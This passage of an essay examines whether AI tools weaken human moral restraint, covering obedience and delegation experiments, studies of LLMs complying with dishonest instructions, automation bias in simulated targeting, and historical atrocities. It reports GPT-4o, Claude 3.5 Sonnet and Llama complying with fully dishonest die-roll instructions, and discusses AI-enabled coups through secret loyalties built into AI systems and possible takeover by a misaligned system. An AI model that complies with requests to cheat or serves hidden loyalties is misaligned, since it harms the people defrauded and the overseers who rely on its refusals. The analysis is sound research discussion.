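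Explicit orders from the experimenter had the strongest influence. When he let volunteers choose the voltage themselves, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. When he told them to continue and then left the room, 9 of 40 went to the maximum. Volunteers were more willing to hurt the victim when they were farther from him, and less willing when they were farther from the experimenter. This suggests that a tool that supplies the judgment could weaken restraint more than one that only adds distance, though a recommendation on a screen is very different from a scientist standing behind a volunteer and insisting.

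Researchers still dispute what Milgram measured. Many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts in his script. Volunteers who couldn't see the victim may have found it easier to suspect a trick, so some of the obedience at a distance could have come from disbelief. Haslam and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no measure of belief. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out somebody else's wishes, but *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes his explanation as increasingly unconvincing.

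Repeating the experiment cannot easily settle these disputes. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, used a virtual environment because they held that ethical objections rule out direct studies. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, did run an experiment of Milgram's type, and told some participants that they would change places with the victim afterwards. Most people obeyed completely whether or not they expected this. The level of obedience was similar to Milgram's, but the prospect of revenge oddly had no effect, possibly because participants did not take the shocks entirely seriously.

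### Killing ladybirds by remote control

The ladybird experiment by Katz and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because the participants thought they were killing something and nobody pressed them to continue. The researchers told students they were testing a machine for crushing insects. A conveyor belt held ten ladybirds, and each student had to kill at least two but could stop after that. The switch only operated a noisemaker. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others sat in another room and saw and heard it over a video link. Of the 219 students, four refused to take part and ten did not believe the insects were dying, which left 205.

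The remote students reported less negative emotion, averaging 5.1 on a nine-point scale against 5.9 for those beside the machine. They also killed slightly more ladybirds beyond the required two, 5.0 on average against 4.4, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues with the same machine, remote participants killed significantly more insects but did not feel significantly better about it. In both experiments, remote participants killed more and felt less bad on average, so remote control may well have a small effect on both killing and feelings, but neither experiment found a clear effect on both.

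Katz and colleagues also found that students who felt worse had killed fewer insects, and suggest that negative emotion holds people back. This is plausible, but the students described their feelings only afterwards, and a student who had just crushed ten ladybirds had some reason to understate how bad it felt.

The researchers thought remoteness might have made the task easier because the remote students found it less vivid, thought about it more abstractly or valued its benefits more. The two groups did not differ significantly on these measures, but they did differ in how far away they felt. A sharp picture may therefore not be enough to remove the sense of distance, although Blair and House's drone crews watched their targets for weeks and the students watched for minutes. Seeing who is affected can make a difference in other settings. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial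 Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, found that people behaved more selfishly when a filter blurred the other person's appearance.

### Asking a machine to cheat

The students in the ladybird experiment pressed the same kind of switch whether they were beside the machine or in the next room. With AI, people can also choose how much to say about what they want done. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether this makes them more dishonest. The whole project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

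In the first experiment, 597 people each saw ten rolls of a die in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Reporting honestly would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a 6 would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

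| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Choose a set of honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest reports to train it | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

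In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. Among those who did, the percentages were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues had expected the examples and the dial to encourage cheating, because they let people get a dishonest result without saying exactly how. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "when I roll a one, report a six". People who wrote rules had to write something like this to cheat. To the researchers' surprise, about a quarter of them did, compared with 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule feels less like lying than telling ten separate lies.

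The dial may be a flawed measure of dishonesty because it had seven settings, so a participant could easily move it slightly away from complete accuracy without thinking of this as cheating. But the result held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that the way people instruct a machine can make them act worse, but much weaker evidence that it makes them feel better. The researchers asked about moral emotions at the end of each study and found no pattern they could clearly interpret. The idea that the dial lowered the "moral cost" of cheating is plausible, but they inferred it from what people did, much as earlier researchers had presumed moral disengagement without measuring it.

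The effect also doesn't seem to depend much on the agent being a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person and for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine for more. A fourth study used a tax game in which participants earned money and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but real difference. The vague dial increased dishonesty far more than AI alone did.

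Targeting systems can allow similarly vague instructions. An officer who lowers Lavender's cut-off score asks for more targets without naming anyone, and a commander can call for more strikes without saying whose house to bomb. The die-roll results give some reason to worry about such instructions, although a commander trying to win a war has different motives from participants who stood to gain about 25 cents.

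### Who refuses a dishonest instruction

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to the agents. They recruited 975 people as human agents and paid them a bonus for following the instructions. Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to be completely dishonest in the die-roll task, 42% of the humans complied, compared with 93% of the machines, according to the Max Planck Society. In the tax game, 26% of the humans and 61% of the machines complied.

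The machines still complied far more often than the humans when the researchers gave each the instructions written for the other, so the wording of the requests did not explain the difference. In further tests of the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the fully dishonest instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

Warnings reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness was less effective than an outright ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's own instruction. A ban like that works only if somebody has foreseen the particular offence. All the models in these tests are now well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. (Of the four, GPT-4 was the oldest and the easiest to restrain.)

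Replacing a human agent with a machine removes someone who might have refused, even if the person giving the order feels just as guilty and asks for just as much as before. More than half of the human agents in the die-roll task refused to cheat fully, even though it cost them money. Some people in the earlier cases also stood between an order and its result: the shooter at Rovno who could not go on, the British drone pilot who would not fire at the farmer, and Colleen Taylor at the Australian welfare department. Taylor's example shows that such people do not always prevent the harm, but replacing them with a machine that never refuses removes the chance that they will. Machines also make delegation easier, so the number of dishonest acts could rise even if nobody became more willing to ask for them.

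### Whether people look for relief

Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* is unusually useful because participants could choose the tool themselves, whereas institutions chose it in the cases so far. In a dictator game, each participant had $10 to divide with another person, who had no say, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the other person a payment code, and the experiment took much longer.

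About 35% of participants accepted the delay and involved ChatGPT. They gave away significantly less money than the others. People who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were more likely to use it, and so were people with prosocial attitudes.

That last result is the most revealing. Someone who wants the $10 but feels bad about taking it has something to gain from sharing the decision with ChatGPT, while a person who cares only about money has no reason to consult it. If this is what happened, the people who used ChatGPT were those who most needed relief, and their discomfort would probably otherwise have made them generous. In an institution, a tool like this might have most effect on the operators who would have been most likely to object.

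Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may already have been planning to keep more. But prosocial people would normally be expected to give more, so their temperament alone should have raised the amounts given with ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a comparison with an ordinary computer program that did not act as an agent. This helps to separate the AI's supposed responsibility from a general liking for automation, but it does not rule out that some participants were just curious about a famous chatbot.

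The die-roll experiments suggest the opposite. When people could choose whether to delegate, Köbis and colleagues predicted that more would do so if they had the examples or the dial, which offered an excuse, but about half delegated whichever method they had. In the later studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. So people used the excuse when they had it, but did not seem to seek it. One explanation is that the dictator game involves taking money from a particular person, whereas false die rolls cost only the researchers, so people who cheat have less guilt to escape.

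Using an AI adviser to escape other people's blame may not work very well. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged decision-makers who had followed selfish advice. On a scale where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser, they gave human advisers 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. The difference is very small, but if anything, people placed slightly more responsibility on human advisers.

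In another experiment, reported in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. They rated the human's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 when the AI's part was small and 3.9 when it was large. But the descriptions also gave the human less authority as the AI did more, so lower ratings were to be expected. Both experiments measured how outsiders judge a decision-maker, who may feel guilty even if nobody blames him.

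### Military cadets who felt less responsible

Three experiments with Belgian military personnel directly measured how responsible participants felt. Two of them also examined the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Researchers can ask people about this feeling, but people may give the answer that sounds respectable. Researchers can also ask them to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. The interval usually seems shorter when people have acted intentionally, so a longer estimate may indicate a weaker sense of agency.

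*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot study of 31 cadets, who played drone operators looking at a radar grid. If an enemy appeared and the cadet held fire, five allied soldiers would die. If the cadet attacked, allies standing near the enemy might die instead. For example, attacking near 20 allies, each with a 10% risk of being killed, would kill two on average, which was better than losing five by holding fire. At a 50% risk, attacking would kill ten on average.

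The cadets did the task with basic visual help, with an added scale showing the risk, and with a yes-or-no recommendation. After each round they rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. But the level of help did not significantly change how often they attacked, and it did not change their time estimates. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation (96% of the time) than with the risk scale (93%). The sample was small, though, so the study may have missed a modest change in the number of attacks.

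In the main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same team gave cadets either an aggressive or a cautious AI adviser. This time the advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations. The cadets felt less responsible with either adviser, so an AI that urges caution could make an operator act less violently but also feel less responsible.

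The time estimates are harder to interpret because they indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult situations in the main study, but a weaker one in the pilot. Salatino and colleagues cite earlier work on flight simulators in which people's sense of agency, by this measure, declined as automation increased. The measure may reflect something real, but its results for moral decisions are not yet consistent.

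A third experiment added time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, in situations that could also involve civilians. Felt responsibility averaged 75 out of 100 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4. Both differences were statistically significant, but participants still felt largely responsible when they had AI. The number of attacks depended on the situation, and the researchers report that AI had no effect on it.

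The drop in felt responsibility appeared in all three experiments, so it is fairly well supported, at least among Belgian cadets. It may be reasonable to feel less responsible for a decision when somebody else has helped with it. It would be worrying if operators then took less care, but these experiments do not show that they did.

### Following bad advice about whom to kill

Automation bias is easier to see when the advice is worthless. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants they were operating an armed drone and reminded them that children could suffer and die if they made mistakes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilian allies. One picture then returned without its symbol. Participants had to remember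 the missing symbol, hear a robot's opinion, and then decide whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 online participants in the second did so 67% of the time. They changed their decisions about killing at similar rates. The robot's advice was random, so following it made them less accurate. After it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, which is worse than chance.

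It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or only a projection. A robot that talked and reacted like a person was slightly more persuasive than a plain machine, but even the plain machine changed people's minds 65% of the time. Participants trusted the robot most when they thought it was intelligent and when they had been unsure themselves.

People who had first identified the target as civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. The participants seem to have still cared about the victims, but they held a false belief about who was in the picture. An operator in that position could feel entirely responsible and still kill the wrong people.

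Participants had no way to check the robot's advice. Once the symbol had gone, they could only choose whether to trust their memory or the robot, so the experiment does not quite show that people check less when they have AI. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable for someone who is guessing, even though it turned out badly here. The Lavender officers, by contrast, could have opened the raw intelligence.

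Other experiments made it easier for people to check the advice. Salatino and colleagues describe one in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to look for dangerous objects in each X-ray image of luggage, with or without a decision aid. People accepted many of the aid's wrong recommendations even though the image was in front of them, and time pressure harmed their performance whether or not they had the aid. In another, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions and could accept or reject automated advice. They caught fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. These results are clearer signs of weak checking, and the time limits are close to the 20 seconds that Abraham's source described.

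According to the research that Salatino and colleagues review, people are poor at noticing the failures of machines that are usually right. When a reliable system made a mistake, people also made fewer correct decisions if it had recommended an action than if it had only provided information. These effects don't depend on distress, because a person who has never felt bad about the work can still stop checking after the machine has been right all morning.

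### Robot and human advisers

Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so their participants might have deferred to anybody. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. They then had to decide how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to losing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

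After the cadets had answered once, the assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty cadets, or 48%, moved towards this advice. The share was 49% among those advised by the robot and 48% among those advised by the human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died, and 28 of the 30 moved again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended at their original answer, and most of the others were more protective of civilians than at the start.

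Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet as many people changed their answer after the robot's advice as after the human's. With only 21 people in the human group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, and people asked the same question again may change their answer because they think they are supposed to. The cadets quickly returned to their first answer, which suggests that the advice had not changed their values much.

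In two studies of moral dilemmas for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had about equal influence. The first study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to save the greater number had little effect on people's choices, but advice to follow a moral rule against the sacrifice did change them. This conflicts with the first half of Tossell and colleagues' result but fits the second half, in which the cadets readily accepted advice to spare civilians. AI advice may be most persuasive when it matches what people are already inclined to do.

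If AI and human advisers are equally persuasive, the danger of AI in a targeting office may come more from the number of recommendations it can make than from any special authority it has, since a human adviser cannot propose thousands of targets in a week.

### From coins and simulations to real harm

The experiments on cheating involved small sums of real money. Scores on the die-roll task predict some everyday misconduct, such as dodging fares and deceiving customers, so the results probably apply fairly well to small dishonesties. Letting managers in a welfare office set a savings target without saying how to reach it is similar to letting them set the dial. The results are harder to extend to killing, because people have much stronger inhibitions against it than against lying about a die roll. An excuse that is enough for someone who cheats may be useless to an executioner, although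 the executioner may also want an excuse much more.

Participants in the military simulations knew that nobody would die. Such experiments can show how people combine advice with their own judgment, and the results on accepting wrong advice probably apply well to real operations, because a tired officer and a student in a laboratory have much the same limits of attention and memory. The experiments are less informative about moral distress, because participants had little reason to feel it. A cadet who rates his responsibility at 59 for attacks on a white square may feel very differently about attacking a house with a family in it.

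Milgram's volunteers and the ladybird students mostly thought they were causing physical harm, but no AI advised them or acted for them. Researchers could add AI to such an experiment without hurting anyone. Software could recommend which of the ten ladybirds to crush, or crush them itself once a student had set a dial. The researchers could record how bad the students felt, how many insects they killed, and whether they noticed when the software chose one they had been told to spare.

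## Whether operators' distress restrains harm

Laboratory experiments show what one person does with a switch or an adviser. Armies and welfare departments act through hundreds or thousands of people, and the worry about relieving operators' distress is largely about what happens when all of them become easier to direct. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Harm on a large scale needs many people to carry it out.
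2. Some of them find it wrong or unbearable, and some of these refuse, work slowly, report it or leak it.
3. Their resistance sometimes stops the harm or reduces it.
4. A tool that relieves their distress makes them less likely to resist, and a tool that does their job removes them altogether.
5. Such tools therefore make large-scale harm easier.

Few would dispute that large-scale harm has needed many people to carry it out. Even the gas vans needed drivers, guards and people to bury the dead. It is much less certain that distress leads people to resist, or that their resistance achieves anything.

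### How few policemen refused at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, the German Reserve Police Battalion 101 arrived in the Polish village of Józefów with orders to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. Its men were mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and few had seen combat. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from the interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the orders with tears in his eyes. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed.

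More men dropped out during the day. Some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy, and others asked to stop after their first victims. One shot until the fourth round, then ran into the forest and vomited. In *Ordinary Men*, a book excerpted in The Montréal Review in 2024, Browning estimates that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. The other 80 to 90% killed, although almost all of them were horrified and disgusted at first.

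Fear of punishment does not explain the difference. Browning notes that in hundreds of postwar trials, no defendant could document a case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. One lieutenant at Józefów openly refused to take part, and Trapp protected him. The lieutenant later returned to Hamburg and was promoted. Other refusers got extra guard duty. Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to shoot even if an individual did not, so anyone who stepped out left the "dirty work" to his comrades, in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to.

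Most refusers said they were "too weak" to kill, not "too good". This made their refusal easier to tolerate but less effective, because officers could give them other work without discussing whether the killing was wrong. When the shooting went too slowly, the officers sent another company into the forest. Trapp spent the day weeping and complaining about his orders, but the battalion killed everyone it had been told to kill. Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter".

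The distress also faded through repetition and divided labour, without any new device. Men who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings easier. For much of the work that followed, the police surrounded ghettos while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps drove the Jews onto trains to Treblinka. The policemen described these deportations with little sense of responsibility, saying, "I was only in the police cordon there."

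Some men did show restraint when nobody was watching. They told the interrogators that during ghetto clearings they had disobeyed orders to shoot infants or people in hiding. They had obvious reasons to say this, but Browning finds the pattern similar to that in Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was away. This complicates Filler's proposal that targeting systems should record every decision, because in an institution with murderous orders, a complete log would expose the men who had quietly spared someone.

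### When one report is enough

Disclosure can restrain harm when refusal does not. A firing squad can still carry out an execution if one member refuses to shoot, but a secret is kept only if everyone who knows it stays silent.

Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who rescued villagers at My Lai, also complained angrily to his superiors that day, and commanders ordered the troops to stop killing, but by then the troops had killed several hundred people. The army concealed the massacre for a year. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about it from men who had, including one who had refused to fire. In March 1969 he wrote to about thirty politicians and officials, and his letter led to a criminal investigation. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a military policeman at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, gave investigators a disc of photographs of guards abusing prisoners. Courts martial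 later convicted eleven soldiers.

Both disclosures came too late for the first victims, and most of the senior officers involved escaped conviction. Neither Ridenhour nor Darby had carried out the harm, so the operators' distress was only part of what caused the disclosures. It also helped that soldiers talked and that people close to the events heard them or saw their pictures.

Most people who know of an abuse may not report it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. The share who would report in practice may be smaller than the survey suggests, because agreeing on a questionnaire is much easier than denouncing a friend.

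In a large organisation, one person's report may be enough to check an abuse. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has one chance in a thousand of reporting it, and that they all decide independently. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know. That is about 86% with 2,000 people and about 2% with 20. Probasco compared targeting staffs of these two sizes, the larger from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the smaller using Maven. If a tool kept all 2,000 people but made each of them half as likely to report, the chance would still be about 63%. In this example, replacing people weakens the check far more than relieving their distress does.

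The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people do not decide independently. At Józefów most men stayed in line partly because the others did. But in a version of Milgram's experiment that Browning describes, actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and 90% of the volunteers then stopped too. A tool that isolates each operator at a screen could spare him pressure from his comrades, but it could also keep him from seeing anyone refuse.

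### Staff shortages and numbness

Distress may also limit harm by making people leave, or by keeping them from applying. Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that the number of people willing to operate drones limits how much drone violence a government can use. The US Air Force was chronically short of crews when the article appeared. Reports mostly attributed the shortage to long shifts and fatigue, and Enemark suggests that the risk of moral injury contributed. Even if that is right, a shortage is a crude restraint, because it prevents justified strikes as well as unjustified ones and leaves the remaining crews more tired.

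Distress can also fade in a way that makes people more dangerous. In *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, Chapa warns of the fighter who compartmentalises violence so effectively that she no longer sees the horror in it, and eventually stops seeing the humanity of noncombatants. Counselling or rest might restore some restraint in such a fighter. Whether relief weakens a person's resistance to doing harm therefore depends on how they get it. The Belgian cadets who felt less responsible with an AI adviser did not simply become more willing to attack.

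### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

The argument is stronger when a machine replaces the operator. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies it to the seizure of a state. A person who wants to take power illegally normally needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government, and many others to go along. Once AI systems can do this work, that person would no longer need to persuade people who might refuse. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

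In some cases, refusal did stop a coup. In August 1991 Soviet officials who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting them, protected by a large crowd. Officers of Alpha, a special unit of the KGB, refused to attack, and the coup collapsed the next day. Conscience may not have been their only reason. That January the unit had helped storm a television tower in Vilnius, where Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians, and Gorbachev had then denied giving the order. The officers had reason to expect to be blamed again.

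One reply is that soldiers' consciences rarely determine whether a coup succeeds. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. If so, operators' distress would matter less, but replacing soldiers with machines would be no safer. A plotter with human troops has to worry about what each soldier thinks the others will do, and obedient machines would remove that uncertainty as well as the distress.

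A more hopeful reply is that developers could train AI systems to refuse orders to help with a coup. Such systems would not fear their officers or their comrades' contempt. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with checks for hidden loyalties. Human soldiers have carried out many coups, so an army of machines that reliably obeyed the law might be an improvement. But somebody has to want such an army and be able to verify that it would obey the law. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to let robots refuse orders among the objections to his own programme.

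A plotter would also have to trust the machines. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with one of the paper's authors, is about people who use AI to take power, not AI that takes it for itself. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page argues that the two dangers are connected, because someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily also use people to control the AI, which makes it very easy for a misaligned system to take over. This risk might deter a careful plotter. For everyone else, it makes the loss of human cooperation more serious, because replacing people with AI removes those who could have restrained either the plotter or the AI.

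### The case for machines without fear or anger

Arkin thinks people are a poor safeguard, writing that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". He expects armed robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not to be perfectly ethical. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether someone is a threat may shoot to save himself, whereas a robot need not protect itself and can wait. It also would not try to avenge a comrade. Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

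The army survey gives some evidence that soldiers' emotions can contribute to abuse. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to say so. Troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations. A person can feel moral distress without being angry, but war tends to produce both, and an army that preserves its soldiers' emotions to restrain them will also preserve the emotions that lead to abuse.

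The survey shows that people behave badly, but it does not show that machines would behave better. Arkin concedes that his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation and that the problem of distinguishing civilians from fighters remained unsolved. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

Browning distinguishes two kinds of atrocity, and Arkin's argument is strong for the first but fails for the second. Some atrocities, including My Lai, come from what Browning calls battlefield frenzy, when embittered soldiers take revenge. Others are "atrocity by policy", which people carry out because their government has ordered it, even if it horrifies them, as at Józefów. A machine without anger could prevent the first kind. It would prevent the second only if its legal limits overrode its commander's orders. Arkin points out that genocidal thinking is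 alien to AI, but a machine that follows orders could carry out a genocide without thinking that way.

Arkin also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report violations. That could supply reports that many troops say they would not make. Like a log of decisions, though, these reports would protect civilians only if somebody outside the unit received them and wanted to stop the abuse.

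Some critics would still object if the machines behaved perfectly. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but thinks it is strong enough to justify banning them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply to an earlier objection about who would be responsible for the deaths. They argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, and that some would.

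### The duty to protect one's own people

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that armies must use drones when they can. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, sets out Strawser's "principle of unnecessary risk". Under this principle, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The chosen means must also not violate justice or make the world worse.

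Strawser had physical danger in mind, but his principle extends to psychological harm. If an army may not risk a pilot's life for nothing, it should not risk his sanity for nothing either. However, the duty applies only when the goal is good and the protection does not interfere with the person's ability to act justly. If an operator's distress helps him notice that a strike is wrong, a tool that removes it could interfere with that ability. The principle therefore gives armies a strong reason to relieve distress that serves no purpose, but it does not establish which distress that is.

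The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers should accept some risk to themselves to save civilians, and that their willingness to do so is the best sign that they mean to spare civilians. Olsthoorn objects that if drones put fewer civilians at risk, an army that sent manned aircraft would endanger its pilots and more civilians to prove its valour. The same objection applies to operators' suffering, because an operator's nightmares may be evidence that he takes killing seriously but don't help the people he has killed.

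Leaving operators in distress as a safeguard is also unfair to them. The most conscientious suffer most, callous colleagues suffer hardly at all, and the people who set the policy may never hear about it. The Józefów massacre makes it hard to argue that distress restrains harm well enough to justify this suffering.

The wish to spare operators suffering does not justify taking away the knowledge or authority that lets them object. An army can tell an operator whom he is about to kill, let him decline, and give him counselling afterwards. Some distress will remain, because a person who knows he has killed a child will usually suffer.

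### Moral deskilling

A tool can also slowly weaken moral judgment in people who felt no distress. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares moral judgment with the skills of craftsmen whose work machines took over. People learn to judge well by facing hard situations, choosing, and seeing what follows. If a machine regularly makes these choices for them, they get less practice and may lose the ability or never acquire it. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, but thinks technology could also improve moral skills if people designed it for that purpose.

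Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply the idea to military decision-support systems. They start from Aristotle's view that practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it, comes from habit. An officer who repeatedly accepts a system's recommendations forms a habit of accepting them. Deskilling could therefore occur even if the system is more accurate than the officer, because he would get good results without learning to recognise a bad one. They think it would be imprudent for commanders to ignore useful tools, but they want training with AI to include training against overreliance.

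The idea is plausible, but both papers argue for it philosophically and do not measure anyone's judgment. Practice can also make killing easier, as it did for the policemen of Battalion 101, who had a great deal of it. It improves moral judgment only if people can reflect on what they have done and act differently next time. Software may do little further damage to the judgment of an officer who already approved targets under a quota without it.

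### The moral crumple zone

Operators can lose control over a decision and still be blamed for it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a person with limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it.

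One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The pilots made serious errors after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. In a similar case in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to predict her path. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

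The same tool can act as a moral buffer, which makes an operator feel less responsible than he is, and as a moral crumple zone, which leads others to hold him more responsible than he was. For example, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name may feel that the machine has chosen the targets. If an inquiry later found his approval in the log, an institution that needed somebody to blame could blame him, and his relief would end.

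The prospect of blame could make operators more careful, as it may have done for the officers of Alpha, but it could also make them follow the machine's recommendations. If an officer rejects a recommended target who later kills someone, the decision was plainly his own, whereas if he accepts a mistaken recommendation, he can point to the system and the procedure. An institution that wants its staff to object would have to protect those who reject a recommendation in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong.

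### Measuring refusals and reports

The most direct evidence would be how often operators refuse, dispute a decision or report harm before and after an institution adopts a tool. An army could introduce the tool in some units a year earlier than in others and compare them, which would help to separate its effects from changes in the war. Researchers would need rates per person as well as totals, since a smaller staff will file fewer reports even if each member is as willing as before. They would also need to record what happened to the objections, because Robodebt managers carried on after their staff objected. The study would have to run for years, since deskilling may not appear in a short trial.

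A fall in refusals would not by itself prove that the check had weakened. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong and officers reject 30 of them, so 20 go ahead. A new system reduces the wrong proposals to 20. If officers reject 12 of these, refusals have fallen by more than half, but officers still catch 60% of the errors. If they reject only 4, the check is much weaker, but 16 wrong strikes go ahead instead of 20. Arkin could fairly reply that the weaker check has come with fewer deaths.

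The loss would become visible if a commander loosened the criteria so that 200 of every 1,000 proposals were wrong. Officers who still caught 60% of the wrong ones would let 80 through, while those who caught 20% would let 160 through. Better software would not help, because it would be applying the commander's criteria correctly.

Researchers could test this in exercises by planting mistaken targets among the genuine ones and having a commander issue an unlawful order. They could compare how many officers objected in units with and without the software, and ask them separately how distressed they had been. If the officers with the software were less distressed but objected just as often, the exercise would provide no evidence that relieving distress made them less likely to object.

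## Interface designs meant to keep operators aware of harm

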